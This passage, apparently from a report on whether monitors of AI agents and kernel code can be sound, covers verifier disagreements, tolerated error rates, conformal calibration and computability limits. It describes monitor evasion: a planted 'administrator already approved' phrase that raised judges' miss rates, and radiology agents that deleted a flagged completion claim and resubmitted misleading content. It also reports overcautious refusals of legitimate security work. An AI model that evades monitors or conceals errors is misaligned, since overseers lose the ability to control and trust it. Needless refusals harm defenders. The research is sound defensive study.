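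PREVAIL is not a better monitor than the Linux kernel in every respect. When Derri and colleagues tested 144 programs, the 2019 version of PREVAIL and version 4.19 of the Linux kernel each accepted 143, including the one that the other rejected. The newer version of Linux accepted all 144, while the newer PREVAIL accepted only 140. The newer PREVAIL accepted the program that its predecessor had rejected but rejected four that its predecessor had accepted. Derri and colleagues suspect that an update introduced a fault, but this still needs investigation.

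Two reasonable designs can disagree about the payment program. A verifier that follows each path accepts it, but an analyzer that joins branches and records differences, as PREVAIL does, would reject it, because after the first test it would not retain the fact that the payment to supplier A happened exactly when the part was in stock.

If the policy follows the current monitor, such disagreements between monitors mean that compliance depends on which product the company uses. Under a behavioural policy, the company could use the disagreements to reduce false alarms. If both monitors are sound for that policy, acceptance by either one proves that the program is safe, so the company could run both and raise an alarm only if both reject. Acceptance by a monitor that checks a weaker policy would not be enough. In 2019, for example, PREVAIL checked that programs with loops used memory safely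 but not that they would finish, so its acceptance proved less than Linux required.

### How developers cope

Developers have dealt with a changing standard in several ways. Trail of Bits describes osquery, a tool for monitoring an organisation's computers, whose developers write programs that even the earliest verifiers would accept. They avoid loops and other features that only newer verifiers allow, so the oldest verifier has become their fixed standard and they don't benefit from most of the gains in precision. SysmonForLinux, another monitoring tool, has several versions of its programs for different kernels, which lets its developers use newer features but gives them more code to maintain and test.

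Other developers have changed what their programs do. Cilium, a networking project, had a loop that skipped over the optional headers at the start of a packet. Gershuni and colleagues report that the loop had many branches, so the developers capped it at four headers to stay within the verifier's complexity limit. Packets can have more than four, and Cilium gave up the ability to process those. An agent that had to satisfy the company's analyzer might also give up useful options, for instance by never splitting an order between suppliers, and the company would not see the loss in its record of alarms.

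Testing in advance is difficult because the verdict depends on more than the kernel's version. Trail of Bits notes that the verifier can reach different verdicts on two computers with the same kernel version if their configurations differ. The verdict can also depend on the compiler, which translates a program into eBPF instructions. When Derri and colleagues compiled the same test program with three versions of one compiler, the verifier could handle the most loop repetitions in the program compiled with the oldest version. To make testing easier, Trail of Bits built a prototype that runs the verifier outside the kernel, so that developers could eventually test a program against many kernel versions on one machine. The prototype worked with version 5.18 but needed much more work to support others.

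### What a rejection tells the developer

Unpredictable verdicts from the verifier would be less of a burden if they came with good explanations. Zheng, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections*, collected 936 reports of rejected programs from programmers' forums, software projects and the kernel's own tests. They tried to reproduce the rejections on one recent kernel and obtained 235. In 47% of these, the error code was EINVAL, which means only "invalid argument".

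The verifier also produces a text log, but its final message is often little better. The most common one, that a register holds a number where the program needs a pointer, appeared in 28 rejections with nine different causes. The message also refers to the instruction where the verifier stopped, but the mistake may be much earlier.

In 191 of the 235 cases, the program contained a mistake. In the other 44, the source code was correct, and the problem came from the compiler (18 cases), the environment (14) or the verifier's own limits (12). For example, one program took an address from either of two kinds of packet header, checked it against the end of the packet and then read from it. The compiler rearranged the code so that the verifier could no longer track the address. The fix was to steer the compiler away from that rearrangement.

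These figures don't measure the false alarm rate in ordinary use. The kernel's own tests include programs that developers wrote to be rejected, which raises the share of genuine mistakes. Zheng and colleagues also had to leave out reports that the recent kernel no longer rejected, and some of those may have been false alarms that an update had removed. The study does show that people often can't tell from a rejection and its message whether anyone made a mistake.

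Better explanations also help language models repair programs. Zheng and colleagues wrote bpfix, a tool that reads the verifier's log and finds where the program lost the property it needed. They gave language models 75 rejected programs to repair. Qwen3.6 27B, a medium-sized model, repaired 22 at the first attempt with the ordinary log and 38 with bpfix's explanations.

The kernel's developers have begun to address the problem. For selected failures, Linux 7.3 adds a report with the reason, the line of source code, the earlier events that led to the failure and a suggested repair. For memory errors, the report can state that the verifier "cannot prove" that an access stays within bounds. This wording describes the alarm accurately because it leaves open whether the access would actually go out of bounds. But the developers postponed the reports for programs that exceed the verifier's limits,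 where an explanation matters most because the program may be entirely safe.

### Permission to run

Linux shows that a changing standard can work on a very large scale, but a rejection there has mild consequences. The program does not load, its author changes it and tries again, and nobody records an offence. Kernel developers also do not treat the verifier's rejections as correct by definition. Some developers whose safe programs were rejected filed bug reports, and kernel developers changed the verifier in response. The current version of the verifier therefore determines whether a program may run, but whether the program is safe still depends on its behaviour.

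The company could copy this division. The newest analyzer would decide whether a program may run, so program A would benefit from version 4 immediately and a known gap would close for everyone. An alarm would block the program without counting against the agent. The current version would suit penalties and comparisons between years much less well, because those need stable verdicts. To handle disputes about blocked programs, the company would also need to store the analyzer's version and configuration with every verdict, because a rejection is hard to interpret without them.

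Some developers want to separate the part of the verifier that improves from the part that accepts or rejects programs. A proposal for the Linux Plumbers Conference (2026), a meeting of kernel developers, would move the search for a proof into a tool outside the kernel. The tool would attach a certificate to the program, listing facts such as the range of a pointer at each point in a loop. A checker inside the kernel would then confirm each step of the proof using a restricted set of rules. Program A's certificate could include the fact that its two payments add up to 60, provided that the rules can handle sums. Better tools could get more programs accepted while the checker stayed the same, and anyone could confirm an old certificate years later. The checker would still have to be sound, and a safe program whose proof needed a rule outside the set would have to wait for an update.

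## The view that a policy should state tolerated error rates

Many rules for AI agents depend on meaning, such as rules against revealing secrets, giving dangerous advice or misleading a customer. A certificate can prove that two payments add up to 60, but no proof rule can establish that an email contains no personal data. To apply rules that depend on meaning, a monitor needs a judge, usually a language model or a trained classifier, which sometimes makes mistakes.

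For rules of this kind, Amer and colleagues recommend that the policy state tolerated error rates instead of "the system must never do this". For example, a company's email policy might let the monitor miss up to 2% of the emails that send personal data to outsiders and stop up to 5% of harmless emails in ordinary correspondence. When someone rewords emails to get them past the monitor, the limit on misses would rise to 10%. The data protection officer would review disputed cases.

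A policy of "never" with no stated error rate gives the company's engineers no target, because a monitor that misses one bad email in a thousand and one that misses half of them both fail to meet it.

The company still needs a definition of personal data that doesn't depend on the monitor, because otherwise nobody could count the monitor's errors. An agent therefore violates the policy by sending personal data, as on the behavioural view. The company also breaks its own policy if the monitor exceeds the stated error rates. Replacing the judge with a better one changes the error counts but not which emails count as violations.

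Estimating an error rate requires examples whose correct verdict is already known, as *Persona Guardrail* (2026) points out in describing a monitoring system for agents. Counting alarms is not enough to measure these rates, because if the monitor stops 3% of emails, all of those alarms may be correct or all may be false.

### When blocking does harm

On this view, a policy should limit false alarms as well as misses. *PolicyGuard* (2026) describes a monitor designed mainly to avoid misses. It keeps confidential data out of the prompts that coding agents send, and it blocks a prompt whenever its classifier takes more than ten seconds or returns an unreadable answer. The stated reason is that a leak cannot be undone, while a false alarm "merely inconveniences the developer".

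That is reasonable if the developer can try again. Amer and colleagues reject it as a general assumption because the blocked output may be a warning or a remedy. A research tool might withhold a hypothesis that leads to a treatment, or a security tool might withhold an unfamiliar method that somebody needs to recognise a weakness. The monitor might even block an argument that would have exposed a fault in its own policy, so a lack of criticism among the allowed outputs is poor evidence that the policy is sensible. Amer and colleagues offer these as possibilities and report no cases.

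In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its staff first tried to analyse the attack with commercial providers' models, which meant submitting large numbers of real attack commands. The providers' safety checks could not distinguish investigators from the attacker, so they blocked the requests. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights, on their own computers. A company with no such model ready would have had to handle a live intrusion without this help.

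*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) counted refusals of this sort among 2,390 legitimate requests that student teams made to language models while defending computer systems in a competition. The models refused 12.2% of the requests, including 34.3% of those about analysing malware and 43.8% of those about making systems harder to attack. They refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned authorisation, against 11.6% of the others. When the researchers removed the mentions of authorisation, the refusal rate on the same tasks fell to 13.7%.

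The models date from 2024, and the count includes vague answers as well as outright refusals, so the figures are a poor guide to current models. But they show that an average can hide a much higher rate of false alarms on the most urgent tasks. A policy can deal with this by setting separate limits for different kinds of request. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes scoring each request for its possible benefit to defenders, which would help whoever sets the limits account for the benefit lost by refusing.

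### The frontier between misses and false alarms

Both error rates can be lowered at once only up to a point. In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) works out where that point lies, using the example of an assistant that sends emails and transfers money for a user. The assistant has three policies. It must never email personal data to anyone outside an approved list. It must not transfer more than a set amount to any one recipient in a day. Once the user revokes its access, it must send nothing more.

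A monitor with a trustworthy clock can enforce the transfer limit exactly by keeping a running total for each recipient and each day. To enforce the rule on revoked access, it only has to track whether the user has revoked access. For the rule on personal data, a computer can check whether the recipient is on the approved list, but a judge has to assess the text.

Suppose that the judge gives each email to an outsider a high, middle or low score, and that tests on a large number of emails with known contents gave these results:

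| Judge's score | Emails with personal data | Emails without |
|---|---|---|
| High | 60% | 5% |
| Middle | 30% | 25% |
| Low | 10% | 70% |

If the monitor blocks only emails with high scores, it misses 40% of the emails with personal data and raises false alarms on 5% of the others. If it also blocks emails with middle scores, misses fall to 10% and false alarms rise to 30%. It can reach rates in between by blocking a random share of the emails with middle scores. Blocking half of them, for example, gives 25% misses and 17.5% false alarms. To have no misses, the monitor must block every score that an email with personal data can receive, which here means blocking every email. The conservative monitor in the passport example followed the same principle.

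These combinations lie on a frontier, written roc(β), which gives the lowest possible rate of false alarms when the miss rate is at most β. Each score has a ratio, which is its share of the violations divided by its share of the harmless cases. Here the ratios are 12 for high scores, 1.2 for middle scores and about 0.14 for low ones. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933 that blocking the scores with the highest ratios first reaches the frontier, and Ray applies this result to monitors. No rule that uses only these scores can get below the frontier, however elaborate it is.

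Better information can lower the frontier. Suppose the monitor also records whether the agent opened a customer file before writing the email. Of the 30% of violations with middle scores, suppose the agent had opened a file in 25 percentage points and had not in the other 5. Of the 25% of harmless emails with middle scores, suppose it had opened a file in 5 percentage points and had not in the other 20. The monitor can now block all emails with high scores, plus those with middle scores where the agent had opened a file. It then misses 15% of violations and raises false alarms on 10% of harmless emails. With scores alone, the lowest false alarm rate at 15% misses was about 26%.

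Extra information can never raise the frontier, because the monitor could always ignore it and apply the old rule. It may fail to lower the frontier if it has no bearing on violations. A real judge may also use it poorly. Ray tested this with 123 pairs of tool calls that were identical except that the instruction came from the user in one and from untrusted text returned by a tool in the other. A judge with 7 billion parameters rated the unauthorised call as riskier in 116 pairs. A judge with 3 billion parameters did so in 15 pairs and gave equal scores in the rest. A judge with 0.5 billion parameters gave equal scores in all 123, even though it was given the source of the instruction.

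### A certificate that blocking everything satisfies

A company never knows the exact percentages in such a table and has to set its threshold from a limited number of examples. Ray uses conformal risk control, which gives a guarantee that holds whatever the shape of the score distribution. The company collects *n* emails that it knows are violations and has the judge score them. To hold the miss rate to a target δ, it sets the threshold at the *k*-th lowest score, where *k* is (*n* + 1)δ rounded down, and blocks every email that scores at or above the threshold.

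With 99 examples and a target of 10%, *k* is 10, so the monitor misses a new violation only if the violation scores below the tenth-lowest example. If new violations arise in the same way as the examples did, the new score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. Only ten of those places are below the threshold, so the chance of a miss is at most 10%.

This certificate limits misses but not false alarms. A monitor that blocks everything therefore meets any target, and the method produces such a monitor when it has too few examples. With 17 examples and a target of 5%, (*n* + 1)δ is 0.9, which rounds down to zero. No observed score is then low enough to serve as a threshold, so the monitor has to block every email. The company needs at least 19 examples to avoid this. If the agent takes ten steps and any of them could be a violation, the simplest version of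 the method divides the target by ten, which raises the minimum to 199. Calibrating on whole tasks avoids the division but requires past tasks that resemble future ones.

Ray tested 23 judges on AgentDojo, a set of tasks for studying prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that the agent reads. The judges scored 97 legitimate requests and 35 attacker goals. A random attacker goal scored higher than a random legitimate request 66% of the time with the weakest judge and 86% of the time with the best. Larger models were not consistently better.

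At a target of 5% misses, all 23 judges blocked everything because the calibration half of the data held too few attacks. At 10%, Gemma-2-9B, a medium-sized open model, missed 1% of attacks but blocked 78% of legitimate requests. At 20%, it missed 13.8%, but the true rate could have been as high as 26.4%, so the test did not confirm that it met the target. Ray tried 92 combinations of judge and target. The monitor blocked everything in 24 of them, met the target even after allowing for sampling error in 26, and appeared to meet it in the other 42, where the sample was too small to confirm this.

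The test may have been harder than real use, because the judges had only the text of each request, without the history that a deployed monitor would have, and some attackers' goals look innocent in isolation. On a separate set of 60 tool calls, a judge with 7 billion parameters did much better. At a target of 10%, it missed 6.4% of violations on average and blocked only 3% of harmless calls.

The same monitor has different error rates in different uses. Llama Guard 3, a classifier that Meta built to detect harmful content, flagged 85% of the violations among the 60 tool calls but only 54% of the attacks in AgentDojo, with a false alarm rate of about 10% in both. A company that chose it because of the 85% figure could miss nearly half the attacks in another setting. The policy therefore has to name the use as well as the tolerated error rate.

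### What an agent does after a refusal

All these rates are for a fixed set of proposals from the agent. But an agent may try something else when a proposal is refused, so installing a monitor can change which proposals the monitor has to judge.

Ray proves that data from before the installation cannot determine how well the monitor will perform. The proof compares two agents, one obedient and one persistent, whose first proposal is a violation 20% of the time. The judge gives every proposal the same score, so its scores cannot distinguish violations from harmless proposals. If the first proposal goes through, the next one is always harmless. If the monitor blocks the first proposal, the obedient agent's next proposal is harmless, but the persistent agent's is a violation half the time. Without a monitor, the two agents therefore produce identical records. To prevent every violation, the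 monitor must block all first proposals from either agent and all second proposals from the persistent one. This produces an average of 0.8 false alarms per task with the obedient agent and 1.3 with the persistent one.

A monitor can do better by remembering the proposals it has blocked. In another of Ray's examples, the judge's score for the second proposal never varies, but that proposal is a violation 60% of the time if the blocked first proposal scored high and 2% of the time if it scored low. With the risk of a violation held to 5% per task, the best monitor with a memory averages 0.55 false alarms. The best rule that uses only the current score and the step number averages 0.86, and the best fixed threshold averages 1.14.

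To observe such effects in a working agent, Ray ran a small language model on AgentDojo's tasks with and without a monitor, 949 times in each condition. The two monitors differed in both judge and threshold:

| | No monitor | 7-billion judge, threshold 0.7 | 3-billion judge, threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls blocked | 0% | 12% | 78% |
| Successful attacks | 45 (4.7%) | 30 (3.2%) | 4 (0.4%) |
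| Tasks completed | 25.4% | 24.3% | 18.0% |

The stricter monitor prevented most attacks, but only by blocking more than three-quarters of what the agent tried to do. On office tasks such as handling email and calendars, no attack succeeded even without a monitor. The stricter monitor still blocked 85% of calls on these tasks, and the share of tasks completed fell from 26.4% to 16.3%. The milder monitor's effect on attacks could be due to chance.

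Ray then repeated 389 of the runs and compared outcomes task by task. With the stricter monitor, 34 attacks succeeded only when the monitor was off and 5 only when it was on. With the milder one, the numbers were 29 and 22. Ray concludes that refusals sometimes led the agent into an attack it would otherwise have avoided, a possibility that counting only prevented attacks would have missed. Some of these cases may be noise, since repeating the runs without a monitor changed the number of successful attacks from 45 to 38.

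*Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (2026) reports a similar pattern in agents for radiology departments. With fixed rules as the monitor, 71 of 196 blocks were justified. Half of the unjustified blocks came from a single rule about claims that a task was complete, so correcting it could have removed many false alarms. A serious error remained in 41 of the 170 episodes with at least one justified block, sometimes because the agent deleted the claim that had triggered the block and resubmitted the misleading content.

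The company should therefore measure the rates in its policy with the monitor switched on, and measure them again whenever it changes the agent or the monitor. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) offers a partial alternative for agents whose behaviour changes. It limits how far a new version of an agent may depart from one already known to be safe, and chooses the limit so that the guarantee covers the new version's behaviour. The guarantee still holds only on average, and it assumes that the situations the agent meets stay much the same.

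### Small risks that add up

Checking each step against a threshold can also miss a risk that builds up over several steps. In an example from Solko-Breslin and colleagues, an agent tries to send an outside service a text based on two messages. A classifier puts the chance of confidential information at 45% for the first message and 25% for the second. A monitor that flags only messages above 50% flags neither and lets the agent send the text, even though the chance that at least one message contains confidential information could be as high as 70%.

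The chance that at least one message is confidential depends on how the two risks, 45% and 25%, are related. If the messages are never both confidential, the chance is 70%. If the risks are independent, it is 1 − 0.55 × 0.75, or about 59%. If the second message is confidential only when the first is, it is 45%. Solko-Breslin and colleagues' monitor keeps the probabilities until the agent is about to act, calculates the highest risk consistent with them, and blocks the action if that risk is above the company's limit. With a limit of 50%, the monitor blocks this call because the highest possible risk is 70%.

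This is conservative analysis applied to probabilities. The calculation never understates the risk but may overstate it. If the true figure is 45%, the call was within the limit and the monitor has raised a false alarm. As with program A, this happens because the analysis lacks a fact about how two quantities are related.

The main example follows confidential data through a series of commands. One file has a 90% chance of containing confidential data and a second has a 20% chance. The agent runs the first file through a redaction tool that fails 10% of the time, merges the result with the second file and sends it to a supplier. The first file can leak only if the tool fails, so it adds at most 10% to the chance of a leak. The second adds at most 20%, for a total of at most 30%. Assuming independence would give 27.2%, so a company that blocks at 30% would let the data go if it used that calculation.

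Failures are especially unlikely to be independent when an agent uses the same tool twice. If redaction fails 10% of the time, two independent passes would both fail only 1% of the time. But a tool that misses a name on the first pass will probably miss it on the second, in which case the risk stays at 10%.

Calculating the worst case exactly means considering every combination of true and false facts, and each new fact doubles the number of combinations. Solko-Breslin and colleagues instead track only the probability of each fact and of each pair of facts. Ignoring relations among larger groups makes the calculation manageable and can only raise the calculated maximum, so the result is still an upper bound.

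They tested the method on 197 sequences of shell commands and 377 records of agents using tools, leaving out cases too large for an exact calculation. With the limit set at 50%, their monitor blocked every shell sequence whose worst-case risk exceeded it and no others. A method that assumed independence caught only 70% of the sequences over the limit, as did the best version of a method that applied a threshold to each fact. The new method took an average of 0.2 to 0.3 seconds per case, fast enough to run before each action. On six harder problems from the analysis of cryptographic software, it took about two seconds, longer than an existing tool.

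These results show that the calculation is accurate, but not that the monitor would stop most real leaks. The researchers generated the probabilities for the agent tasks at random and checked the calculation against the exact worst case. In practice, the probabilities would have to come from tests of the classifier and the redaction tool. If a tool made no errors in 100 trials, for example, the company could be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3%. The upper bound on the whole sequence is only as reliable as these figures. It also tends to grow with the length of the sequence and can reach 100% on long tasks that combine many files, even if each file carries little risk. The monitor would then block everything unless the company could supply facts about how the risks are related.

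### Rates, guarantees and attackers

The soundness proof for the interval analyzer covers every program that satisfies the proof's assumptions, while an error rate is an average over cases like those in the test. A monitor with a 2% miss rate may miss the same kind of email every time, and you can't tell from the rate which kind it is.

A calibrated certificate guarantees an error rate only on average, over possible sets of calibration examples as well as future cases. A company calibrates with only one set, so its monitor's error rate may be above the guaranteed average. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) illustrates this with language models that may decline to answer a question. The study set two targets for wrong answers, meant to hold on average, and divided the same data between calibration and testing in 5,000 different ways. In 37% of the divisions, the models exceeded both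 targets. An auditor who finds a rate slightly above the target has therefore not shown that the company calibrated its monitor wrongly. The policy should specify whether the limit applies to the average or to the rate in each audit.

An adversary makes the average unreliable by choosing cases that the monitor misses. Amer and colleagues give a lower bound of ασλ on the expected loss per use, where α is the share of uses that come from an adversary, σ is the chance that the adversary gets a forbidden output past the monitor, and λ is the smallest loss that such an output causes. If one use in a thousand is hostile, half of those succeed, and each success causes a loss of at least 100,000, the company's expected loss is at least 50 per use. This holds even if the monitor errs on only one ordinary email in a million.

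The chance σ can be high even for a crude attack. Ray's only change was to add a short phrase to the text that the judges read, claiming that an administrator had already approved the action. Of the 11 judges, 8 missed clearly more violations, with increases of 20 to 60 percentage points. Gemma-2-9B went from missing 23% to missing 80%. Two of Anthropic's models, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, missed slightly fewer than before, though the difference could be chance. Ray chose this one phrase in advance, but an attacker could try many and keep the one that works best.

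Ray also shows how to allow for an attacker when setting the threshold. If rewording can raise the miss rate by at most η at each step, a monitor calibrated to a risk of δ over *H* steps has a risk of at most δ + *H*η under attack. For a single step with a target of 10% and η of 3%, the company can calibrate to 7% and still meet its target, though it will get more false alarms. But the company needs a proven upper limit on η, and trying out phrases gives only a lower limit, the worst increase found. No stricter calibration target can offset an increase of 57 points, as found for Gemma-2-9B.

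A monitor's error rate can change even if the monitor is frozen. In *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026), a frozen set of thresholds for checking agents' tool calls stayed within a 2% error budget even on tools not used in calibration. But when attackers stopped using the exact wording the detector relied on, a frozen threshold exceeded its budget, with an error rate that averaged 4.8% and reached 60% in the worst case. Recalibrating on the new attacks brought the rate back within budget. A policy that states a tolerated error rate therefore needs a testing schedule, and if it names an adversary, it also needs people who keep looking for new attacks.

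Rewording an email does not affect the other two policies of Ray's assistant, the limit on transfers and the rule on revoked access, because neither depends on the judge. A company can sometimes protect personal data in the same way, by blocking every email to an unapproved recipient once the agent has opened a customer file. If customer files are the agent's only source of personal data, this rule stops every email leak to unapproved recipients, however persuasive the wording. It also stops many harmless emails, so the company would have to decide whether it prefers the rule to a judge that misses a few percent of ordinary cases and perhaps most of the hostile ones.

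## Whether a monitor of AI agents can be sound

A company that blocks every email to outsiders once its agent has opened a customer file accepts many false alarms to avoid missing a leak. The four views first disagree about whether a better monitor could avoid both false alarms and misses, and whether any monitor can be certain of avoiding misses.

If a policy defines a violation as whatever a named monitor rejects, that monitor is sound by definition, and its soundness is no evidence that the company's money or its customers' data are safe. A policy with tolerated error rates requires only that the monitor rarely miss a violation. Under a behavioural policy, the claim that a monitor is sound is a claim about what agents do, and it can be false. Most of what follows therefore concerns behavioural policies.

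### Judging a text before anyone uses it

The main theorem of Amer and colleagues concerns guards, which judge a model's output before anyone uses it. A policy is a set of forbidden texts, and it is decidable if some algorithm always finishes and correctly reports whether a given text is forbidden. The theorem shows that if the model can produce any finite text, a policy has an exact guard if and only if it is decidable. Any guard for an undecidable policy will be wrong about infinitely many texts, and a sound guard will block infinitely many texts that the policy permits.

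The proof is short. A guard is itself an algorithm, so if a guard were exact, running it on a text would decide whether the policy forbids that text. In the other direction, an algorithm that decides the policy can serve as the guard. (A guard may also take the user's prompt into account. To get its verdict on a particular text, one can search through prompts until the model produces that text, which must happen eventually because the model can produce anything.)

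For the second part, suppose a guard were wrong on only 1,000 texts. Adding a list of those texts with the correct verdicts would make it exact, which is impossible if the policy is undecidable. The same argument works for any finite number of errors, so the guard must make infinitely many. A sound guard has no misses, so all its errors are false alarms.

Using a language model as the guard doesn't help, because a language model is also an algorithm. Adding randomness doesn't help either, since Amer and colleagues prove that any guard that tosses coins is wrong at least half the time on some text. A company might instead try to build a model that never produces a forbidden text and so needs no guard. But for some policies, such as a ban on false statements of arithmetic, any such model also has infinitely many permitted texts that it can't produce, which has the same effect as a guard blocking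 them by false alarm.

### Real models and average errors

Real models stop at some maximum length, so they can produce only finitely many texts. An exact guard therefore exists for any policy, because a table could list the right verdict for every possible text. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (the words and word fragments a model works with), a table for texts of 100 tokens would have 10⁵⁰⁰ entries, and somebody would have to find the right verdict for each. Amer and colleagues show that, for an undecidable policy, no algorithm can construct the guard for every maximum length. If one could, it would decide whether any text complies with the policy by constructing the guard for texts of that length. They add that a particular model with a length limit might still have an exact guard that takes little computation to run.

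The theorem also does not account for how often each text occurs. Suppose a finite set of texts makes up more than 99.9% of what a model produces in ordinary use. A guard that passes the permitted texts in this set and blocks everything else is sound, and it blocks a permitted text less than once in a thousand outputs. Such a guard exists for every policy, but it is again hard to build, because someone has to determine correctly which texts in the set are permitted. This is feasible for a narrow use, such as an agent that answers customers with one of 500 replies approved by staff, but much less feasible for an agent that keeps writing new programs.

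### Stopping an action

Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider (2006) proved the corresponding result for code analyzers in *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms*. They showed that a static analyzer can enforce a policy exactly if and only if the policy is decidable. "Halts within 100 steps" is decidable because the analyzer can try every input the program could read in 100 steps, but "eventually halts" is undecidable. An analyzer can still enforce "eventually halts" conservatively by accepting only programs that halt within 100 steps, though it will then reject harmless programs that need 101.

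A run-time monitor can do better than static analysis on some policies. One such policy forbids a program to write to the part of a disk that starts the computer. No analyzer can decide for every program, from its text alone, whether it will ever do so. A monitor can stop the program when it is about to write there.

Amer and colleagues draw the same contrast for AI agents. A monitor that observes every action and can stop each one is exact for any list of named harmful actions. It is not exact when the violation consists in delivering a text that is forbidden because of its effects. Suppose that the company forbids payments to a certain supplier, and that agents may write any program they like:

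| What the policy forbids | What the monitor checks | Can it be exact? |
|---|---|---|
| Texts containing a phrase from a fixed list | The text | Yes |
| False statements of arithmetic | The text | No |
| Programs that would pay the banned supplier | The program's text | No |
| Payments to the banned supplier | Each action, just before it happens | Yes |
| Sending someone a program that would pay the banned supplier | Each action, just before it happens | No |

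In the last case, sending a file is an ordinary action, and the monitor would have to determine what the file does when someone runs it. If the monitor can also watch the machine that runs the file, it can wait for the payment itself and be exact again. Amer and colleagues conclude that companies should control an agent's actions at the boundary of the system where they can, and rely less on judging the text of its requests in advance.

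Waiting works only if the monitor can still intervene when the harmful action arrives. Hamlen and colleagues describe a service that lends a resource to one program at a time and cannot take it back. When a program announces that it has finished, the service lends the resource to the next one. A program must never use the resource after its announcement. A monitor will detect a late use, but by then two programs have the resource and nobody can revoke it. To prevent this, the monitor would have to refuse the announcement of any program that might use the resource later, so it would again have to predict what a program will do.

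Changing what a program can access sometimes removes the need for prediction. In another of their examples, a program must behave as if a certain secret file did not exist. No run-time monitor can enforce this, because the policy compares what a program does with what it would have done without the file. But an administrator can alter the program so that every directory listing it receives omits the file. A program that would have ignored the file behaves as before, and one that would have reacted to it no longer can, so nobody has to determine which kind it is. A company can protect personal data in the same way by giving the agent a copy of the customer file without names and addresses, so that its emails cannot leak them from that source.

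### Why "never" is hard to certify

In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) asks what a gatekeeper can confirm if it must support every verdict with a receipt, a finite piece of evidence that a machine can check in finite time. The main example is the rule "never open the safe".

Any violation of this rule can be proved by giving the number of steps after which the program opens the safe, which anyone can check by running the program for that long. Running a program can't prove compliance in the same way, because a program that has kept the safe closed for a thousand steps may still open it at the next one. Some safe programs can be proved safe by other means, such as the interval analysis that showed program C never spends more than 80. But no system of checkable proofs can cover all safe programs without also covering an unsafe one. The obstacle is again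 the programs that break the rule only if they solve some puzzle. Proving such a program safe would prove its puzzle unsolvable, and by Turing's theorem no checkable system can do that for every unsolvable puzzle.

One of these programs goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens the safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two prime numbers. The program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which was an open problem when Pérez-Acle wrote. It is short and easy to read, and it passed every test up to a million steps, but nobody could certify that it was safe.

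Two other common kinds of rule are harder still. One requires a published report to read the same whichever of two secrets the program was given. The other requires that every customer eventually get an answer. For these rules, no system of receipts can cover all compliant programs or all violations. For example, a customer's year-long wait doesn't prove a violation, because the answer may still come.

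Pérez-Acle proves that, for rules about visible behaviour, receipts can cover every compliant program only if compliance is always permanently established by some finite record of events. Rule writers who want certifiable compliance should therefore require a visible action, such as publishing a signed statement before the program acts. For example, the company could require an agent to obtain a manager's approval before its first payment. Once the record shows an approval with no earlier payment, nothing the agent does later can break the rule. This rule is easier to certify than "never overspend", but it gives less protection because the manager may approve too much.

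For any sound system of receipts, Pérez-Acle constructs a safe program that is about as long as the system and that the system doesn't certify, so the safe programs a gatekeeper misses need not be long or exotic. The program searches for a receipt certifying its own safety and opens the safe if it finds one. If the system issued that receipt, the program would open the safe and the system would be unsound. A sound system therefore never issues it, so the program searches forever and the safe stays shut. Pérez-Acle built these programs for four simple certifiers of 64 to 409 characters. Each program was less than 950 characters longer than its certifier, none was certified, and none opened the safe in 100,000 steps.

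A time limit makes the rule decidable, but not quick to check. If programs may run for at most *T* steps, the gatekeeper can run each one in isolation for *T* steps and see whether it breaks the rule. No quicker check is right about every program, because a program can run the gatekeeper on its own code and then do the opposite of what the gatekeeper predicts. Pérez-Acle wrote such a program against each of eight gatekeepers, with time limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. The gatekeeper that ran the program for the full time limit was right every time, and the other seven were always wrong. A fast check that must never be wrong therefore has to leave some programs undecided, as a conservative analyzer does when it raises an alarm.

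### What a gatekeeper has to accept

These results rule out a gatekeeper that accepts every safe program and no unsafe one, but a company rarely needs one. Pérez-Acle separates the programs that a gatekeeper is obliged to admit, *O*, from all those it is permitted to admit, *P*. If *A* is the set it does admit, the requirement is

*O* ⊆ *A* ⊆ *P*.

A gatekeeper that always reaches a verdict can meet this requirement if and only if some decidable set *A* lies between *O* and *P*. If the gatekeeper may keep some programs waiting indefinitely, it is enough that receipts can cover exactly the programs in *A*. The requirement is again impossible to meet if the company promises to admit every safe program, because *O* and *P* are then the same.

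For instance, the company could promise its suppliers to accept any program that consists only of fixed payments totalling at most 100. Checking whether a program qualifies takes simple addition. The company can keep this promise with the interval analyzer, which adds fixed amounts exactly and also accepts many other programs, such as program C. The analyzer still rejects program A, which is a false alarm, but the company never promised to accept programs like A. An agent that needs guaranteed acceptance can write its order in the promised form. This gives the behavioural view some of the predictability that Java gets from its fixed rules, while the definition of a violation stays independent of the analyzer.

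Simpler sound checks reject more safe machines. Pérez-Acle examined every possible machine of a very small type and admitted only those with no transition that opens the safe. This rule never admitted an unsafe machine. It admitted 71.9% of the safe machines with three states but only 47.3% of those with five, because larger machines more often contain such a transition without ever reaching it.

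### Random programs and hostile ones

To find out how often ordinary programs open the safe, Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, 200,000 at each of eleven lengths from 4 to 24 instructions. Only 1.6% ever opened it. The test ran each program for a fixed number of steps and accepted it if the safe was still shut.

After 8 steps, the test missed none of the unsafe programs with 4 instructions but 30.2% of those with 24, the longest. It missed 2.9% of these longest programs after 16 steps and 0.2% after 32. Across the whole collection, it missed two unsafe programs at 64 steps and none from 128 steps on. Random programs that misbehave therefore tend to do so early, though longer programs need longer tests.

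For the rule about secrets, by contrast, the test kept rejecting compliant programs no matter how long it ran. It rejected between 0.03% and 0.37% of them, depending on their length. Pérez-Acle traced the errors at the two longest horizons examined, 1,024 and 4,096 steps, to programs that published the same endless sequence for both secrets but at different speeds. Running the test longer cannot remove this error, because whenever the test stops, one report is longer than the other and the test finds a difference.

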